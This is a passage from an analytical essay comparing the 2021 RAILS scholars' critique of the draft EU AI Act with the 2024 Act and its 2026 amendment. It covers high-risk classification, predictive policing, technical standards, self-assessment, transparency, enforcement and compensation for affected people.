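Parliament and Council added risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance to the high-risk list, but not for other kinds, such as car insurance. Software that selects tenants for private landlords is still not on the list. In health, the list covers public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for care. It does not cover robots that talk with elderly people or apps that give nutrition advice, both examples from *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024). Martin Ebers, the lead author of the 2021 critique, acknowledges support for the 2024 paper from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and states that the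 research was independent.

Area-based crime prediction is the hardest of the four cases. The software typically uses the times and places of past crimes to forecast where more are likely, and police send patrols there. The RAILS scholars warn of over-policing and systemic discrimination. Crime records partly reflect where officers were looking, so extra patrols can lead to more recorded crime in a neighbourhood, which then leads police to send more patrols.

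The draft's high-risk list included police assessments of the risk that a person would offend, reoffend or become a victim (quoted in Ni Loideain, 2021). The scholars conclude that the list excluded software directed at groups or areas. They are right about areas, since a map of likely burglaries need not profile anyone, but groups were not excluded, because another item covered predictions based on the past criminal behaviour of "natural persons or groups".

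The 2024 Act bans using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The European Commission lists location-based prediction as outside the ban, which fits the wording because the ban covers only assessments of individual people. Location-based prediction is not on the high-risk list either, so the gap that the scholars found in 2021 remains.

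The boundary is less clear when police apply a forecast to an individual. Recital 42 lists place of residence among the relevant personal characteristics, and the Commission's guidelines count applying a group profile to a specific person as profiling. A program that gave a man a high risk score only because he lived on a certain street could therefore be illegal, but it would be legal for a program to send a patrol to his street, even if officers then stopped him there.

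The scholars asked only for a high-risk label, which would let police keep the software but require its provider to examine the data for bias. That duty suits the problem well, since the Commission's guidelines warn that historical crime data can reinforce bias. But the draft defined AI so broadly that the label might also have covered a simple statistical map of last year's burglaries. The scholars did not consider that a longer high-risk list could add to the overregulation they feared.

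### AI in regulated products and systems already on sale

The RAILS scholars also feared that an AI component might undergo two conformity assessments, one under existing product law and another when a manufacturer built it into a machine. They do not mention that the draft had combined the AI check with a product's existing assessment. Still, the maker of the component and the maker of the machine might each have needed an assessment.

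Ebers later described a more concrete problem of overlapping duties. The EU's Machinery Regulation and the 2024 Act both require human oversight, but the details differ. The Machinery Regulation requires records of data on safety-related decisions, while the Act requires automatic logs of events throughout a system's life. Medical-device law lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it, so regulators could approve an opaque diagnostic program because it was more accurate than a transparent one. Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act permits the same trade-off.

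The 2026 amendment addresses part of this overlap. According to White & Case, it removes machinery from the list of products directly subject to the full high-risk rules and leaves AI requirements for machines to further legislation. The 2021 draft had already kept cars, aircraft and trains largely outside its rules. For other products, such as lifts and toys, the Commission may limit the Act's application where product law contains equivalent AI requirements. The amount of duplication that remains will depend on how the Commission uses this power.

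The amendment also clarifies that software that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no health or safety risk. Organisations that want to become notified bodies under both the Act and a product law can now submit one application, but this does not merge the tests on a product.

The RAILS scholars also criticised the draft's treatment of systems already on sale. A new high-risk system would need another assessment after any "substantial modification", but one sold before the duties began would come under the law only after "significant changes" to its design or purpose. The scholars objected that this higher threshold left out external security risks. For example, an old system for ranking CVs could become vulnerable to a new kind of attack without any change to its design. Article 111 of the 2024 Act still exempts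 most older systems until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date.

### Two authors' later views

Ebers still favours a risk-based approach, but argued in 2024 that the adopted law does not truly follow one. He thinks legislators chose the risk categories with little evidence, and quotes the Commission's admission that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. He also objects that the Act neglects the benefits of AI and relies on a fixed list instead of assessing each case. A provider of harmless software in a listed area may therefore have to justify an exemption, while the Act does not apply to autonomous weapons.

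Many technology companies would welcome this argument, so CCIA Europe's support is a reason to examine it closely. The complaint about evidence is convincing, but it applies equally to the 2021 critique, which proposed new high-risk uses without any data on harm. The complaint about benefits is overstated because, as Ebers acknowledges later in the paper, Article 7 requires the Commission to consider a system's benefits when it revises the high-risk list. He wants benefits to be a separate criterion, weighed against the risks.

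Ruschemeier and Bareis call the Act a milestone but mostly want it stricter. They regret that the final text dropped Parliament's proposal to treat the recommendation systems of very large online platforms as high-risk. They would ban AI meant to influence elections, which the Act only classifies as high-risk. They also object that the high-risk label gives legitimacy to lie detectors, which they say have no scientific basis.

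Despite these differences, Ebers agrees with Ruschemeier and Bareis that grading risks is a poor way to protect fundamental rights. Engineers can estimate how often a lift door will injure someone and decide what rate is acceptable. But discrimination against a job applicant is illegal however rarely it happens, and it may cause no measurable damage. This objection also applies to the RAILS scholars' 2021 proposals, because finer risk classes and a longer high-risk list would still treat rights violations as a matter of degree.

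## Who checks high-risk systems, and what affected people can do

The draft requires the provider of a system that ranks CVs to examine its training data for possible biases, but it does not define bias. Ebers and colleagues warn of underregulation because of gaps like this one. Because the requirements are vague, private standards bodies fill in the details, and providers then judge for themselves whether they comply. Market surveillance authorities can intervene later, but they have no precise criteria for deciding whether a system breaks the law. People harmed by a system cannot compensate for weak enforcement by the authorities, because the draft gives them no right to complain or sue.

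Broad requirements and self-assessment have long been normal for goods such as toys. But someone who buys a broken toy usually notices the fault and can sue the seller, while a job applicant may never learn that a biased program caused their rejection. The lack of rights for affected people is therefore more serious for AI than for most products.

### Value choices in technical standards

The scholars accept that standards help technology spread and systems work together. But they object that standards for AI also involve legal and ethical choices, which private bodies would make without democratic oversight or enough influence from consumer and civil-society groups. They add that nobody could challenge the finished standards in court.

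Fairness in recruitment illustrates the problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A ranking system that makes no mistakes selects 50 men and 30 women, so men succeed more often. One that selects 40 of each gives both groups the same success rate but passes over 10 qualified men and selects 10 unqualified women. Engineers can measure both kinds of fairness, but they cannot determine by measurement which kind employers owe applicants.

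The European Commission later came across a similar problem when it considered whether providers could use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, to meet the law's rules on quality management. It told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had rejected the idea, partly because of "foundational differences" in how the standard and the law treat risk.

The scholars' claim about courts was too strong even in 2021. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which they do not mention, the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it could interpret them. Parliament and member states can also object formally to a standard once the Commission has published its reference, and the Commission can then withdraw that reference. But these controls come after the experts have made their choices.

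The RAILS scholars want the law itself to settle which forms of algorithmic discrimination to prohibit, how to reduce bias, how transparent a system must be and how to explain its decisions. Standards bodies would then work out the details for each application. This is a sensible division of labour, but the scholars offer no wording, and a single legal test of fairness would have to suit lending and policing as well as recruitment.

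Parliament and the Council did a little to address this. Article 10 of the 2024 Act still sets no measure of fairness, but it requires providers to look for, and take measures against, biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

### Late standards and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the bodies may also publish a standard without a formal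 vote if the public enquiry on the draft is positive. Both measures save time by giving outsiders fewer opportunities to influence the text, which was the scholars' concern.

By October 2026 the two bodies had published one standard for the law, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers providers' quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision on it in the Official Journal. A CV ranker's provider that follows the standard can therefore presume that its quality management complies with the law, but not that the ranker itself is accurate enough or free of unlawful bias.

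CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, with contributing to this standard from the beginning. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for it. The scholars' description of "missing possibilities" for such groups is therefore too sweeping, although national standards bodies hold the votes.

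In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to disclose which organisations the experts work for, publish the minutes of their meetings and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and noted in it that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The RAILS scholars had made much the same point four years earlier.

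The Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. Officials would check each finished standard against the law before giving it legal effect, but could not dictate its technical content. The Commission also defended keeping drafts and minutes secret, arguing that they are not yet part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

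It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude specialists from AI companies. That is a good reason to let those specialists take part, but it does not explain why the public should not know who employs them.

The balance of interests on the committee is hard to establish. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still had a majority. A year later it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission has no official statistics, and an independent expert could be a consultant with corporate clients.

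The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. These findings are a good answer to the charge that nobody supervises the standards bodies, but the inquiry didn't cover whether legislators should have left them such choices.

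In February 2026 the Commission did not plan to adopt common specifications in place of the late standards, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for more standards, to help companies comply with both the AI rules and existing product law.

### Self-assessment and the breast-implant case

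The scholars welcome checks before sale but think the draft places too much trust in providers. They say a provider could decide whether its software is AI, whether it is likely to cause harm and how to meet the requirements. They are wrong that providers could decide the likelihood of harm, because the draft's list of uses determined which stand-alone systems were high-risk. Their concern fits the 2024 Act better, since it lets providers exempt a listed system that they judge to pose no significant risk.

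The Commission had defended self-assessment by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. The scholars ask it to explore independent checks for at least some high-risk systems. They overlook Article 43(6) of the draft, which let the Commission extend such checks to other stand-alone systems if notified bodies had the capacity. The 2024 Act keeps both self-assessment and this power. Even a provider of biometric identification can generally avoid assessment by a notified body if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, so the experts who write those standards also influence whether an outsider examines the system.

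The scholars cite 400,000 defective breast implants, which they say TÜV Rheinland certified as safe, to show that CE marking can fail. The French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and French authorities stopped their sale in 2010. Estimates of the number of women affected range from about 300,000 to 400,000. TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and design documents but did not test each implant.

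TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, the kind of outside checker that the scholars want to involve more often. It announced all eight of its visits to PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, unless they had evidence of a problem. French appeal courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

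The case therefore suggests that the method of checking matters more than who does it, and does not show that outside checks would fix the weaknesses of self-assessment. EU law now requires surprise audits of medical-device makers. A comparable check for a CV ranker would be to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which would reveal more than reading the provider's documentation.

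### Data, human oversight and transparency

The scholars criticise three of the essential requirements in detail, and the final wording went some way towards meeting each objection.

| Requirement | 2021 draft | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | "free of errors and complete" | The same, but only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | Overseers "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations |
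| Transparency (Article 13) | Users can interpret the output | Deployers can interpret the output; Article 86 adds a right to explanation for affected people |

The scholars call error-free data "quite impossible" and add that some privacy techniques introduce errors on purpose. In randomised response, an old survey method, researchers might ask people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

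About 500 people answer truthfully, and 150 of them say "yes". The other 500 answer at random, and 250 of them say "yes". The total is 400, or 40%. About a quarter of all the records are false, because half the answers are random and half of those are wrong. No single "yes" proves anything about the person who gave it, but researchers can still recover the true rate:

(0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30

Analysts estimate the true rate by subtracting the 25% of people who said "yes" at random, then dividing by the half who answered truthfully. With 1,000 people, this method raises the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 6, which could hide a bias against a small group. It also works only for overall rates, so a provider could not use it to record each applicant's qualifications. The scholars are still right that a dataset full of false records can serve its purpose. Recital 67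 of the 2024 Act states that the data requirement should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques.

Their objection to Article 14 is weaker. They argue that it could indirectly ban some AI systems because nobody can fully understand them. But the draft required overseers to fully understand a system's "capacities and limitations", not its inner workings. A radiologist can know how often a program misses tumours, and on which kinds of scan, without knowing how it reads an image. The word "fully" was still a mistake, since no one can list every limitation of a complex program.

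The scholars also complain that the draft did not oblige users to ensure human oversight, except indirectly by requiring them to follow the provider's instructions. Article 26 of the 2024 Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The scholars object that the draft let providers decide for themselves what makes a system interpretable, and required them to be transparent only to users. An employer would receive instructions for a CV ranker, for example, but applicants would receive nothing. Under Article 26 of the adopted Act, an employer must tell applicants if it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

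The public register gives outsiders another source of information. The scholars were wrong that the draft's register omitted a system's intended purpose, but right that it omitted the type of model and the results of any impact assessment. The 2024 Act adds a brief description of a system's operating logic. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems, with a summary of their impact assessment. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. The scholars wanted the register to cover every AI system that a public authority uses, and it still does not.

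### Authorities and their access to evidence

The essential requirements are binding even without standards, and data protection authorities already apply equally broad terms under the GDPR, so the claim that authorities would have nothing to measure compliance against is overstated. But the scholars also cite the GDPR as evidence that enforcement varies with national budgets and priorities, and vague rules make such differences more likely.

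The RAILS scholars did not expect the European Artificial Intelligence Board to solve this, because it could only advise and the Commission would chair it. Under the 2024 Act, a member state's representative chairs the Board and the Commission has no vote, but the Board's role is still advisory. The Commission gained more power through its new AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. For policing and migration, those authorities must be data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, which partly follows the scholars' advice.

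Several of the scholars' other proposals would have made enforcement harder. They welcome the discretion providers have in planning how to monitor systems after sale, though they criticise such discretion elsewhere. They also want more than 15 days for reporting serious incidents, because software faults are harder to detect than hardware faults. But the 15 days began only when the provider became aware of the incident, so slow detection would not have reduced the time to report it. The 2024 Act keeps this limit for most incidents and sets shorter ones for the most serious, such as 10 days for a death.

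The scholars would also drop the authorities' right to full access to training data. They point out that some datasets no longer exist, and that in federated learning the data never leave the many devices that hold them. They consider access to source code a threat to trade secrets and would have authorities test the systems instead. Testing can reveal that a system that ranks CVs favours men, but an authority may need the data to find out why, or to check whether the provider looked for bias. This proposal is hard to reconcile with their complaint that providers assess themselves.

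The 2024 Act adopts a better compromise. Authorities get access to datasets as far as their work requires. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if testing and other checks have proved insufficient.

### Impact assessments, complaints and compensation

The scholars noted that the draft made the provider assess risks, while the GDPR gives that task to the organisation that uses personal data. They proposed that users also assess the impact of high-risk systems. This makes sense because an employer knows things about its own recruitment that a software company cannot.

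Article 27 of the 2024 Act introduces such an assessment for fundamental rights, but mainly for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank CVs is exempt. Under the 2026 amendment, deployers can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, and the AI Office is to prepare a questionnaire for them.

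Article 85 of the 2024 Act partly answers the scholars' objection by letting any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the law. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and gives the complainant no specific right to go to court if the authority does not act. Under the GDPR, people can sue a data protection authority that fails to respond within three months. The 2024 Act does allow approved consumer organisations to bring collective lawsuits over breaches that harm consumers.

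The right to an explanation in Article 86 comes closer to what the scholars asked for. If a rejection relied on the CV ranker's output and significantly affected the applicant, they can ask the employer to explain the ranker's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human recruiter was involved, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions generally apply only when no person had a meaningful say. But the employer may depend on the provider for the information, and the right does not cover systems that a provider has exempted from the high-risk category.

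On compensation, the scholars asked only that the law state that it does not affect claims for damages. Recital 9 of the 2024 Act confirms that existing rights to compensation remain. The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence, and a court must presume the software was defective if it breached safety rules meant to prevent that injury. The directive does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased CV ranker must still rely mainly on national equality law.
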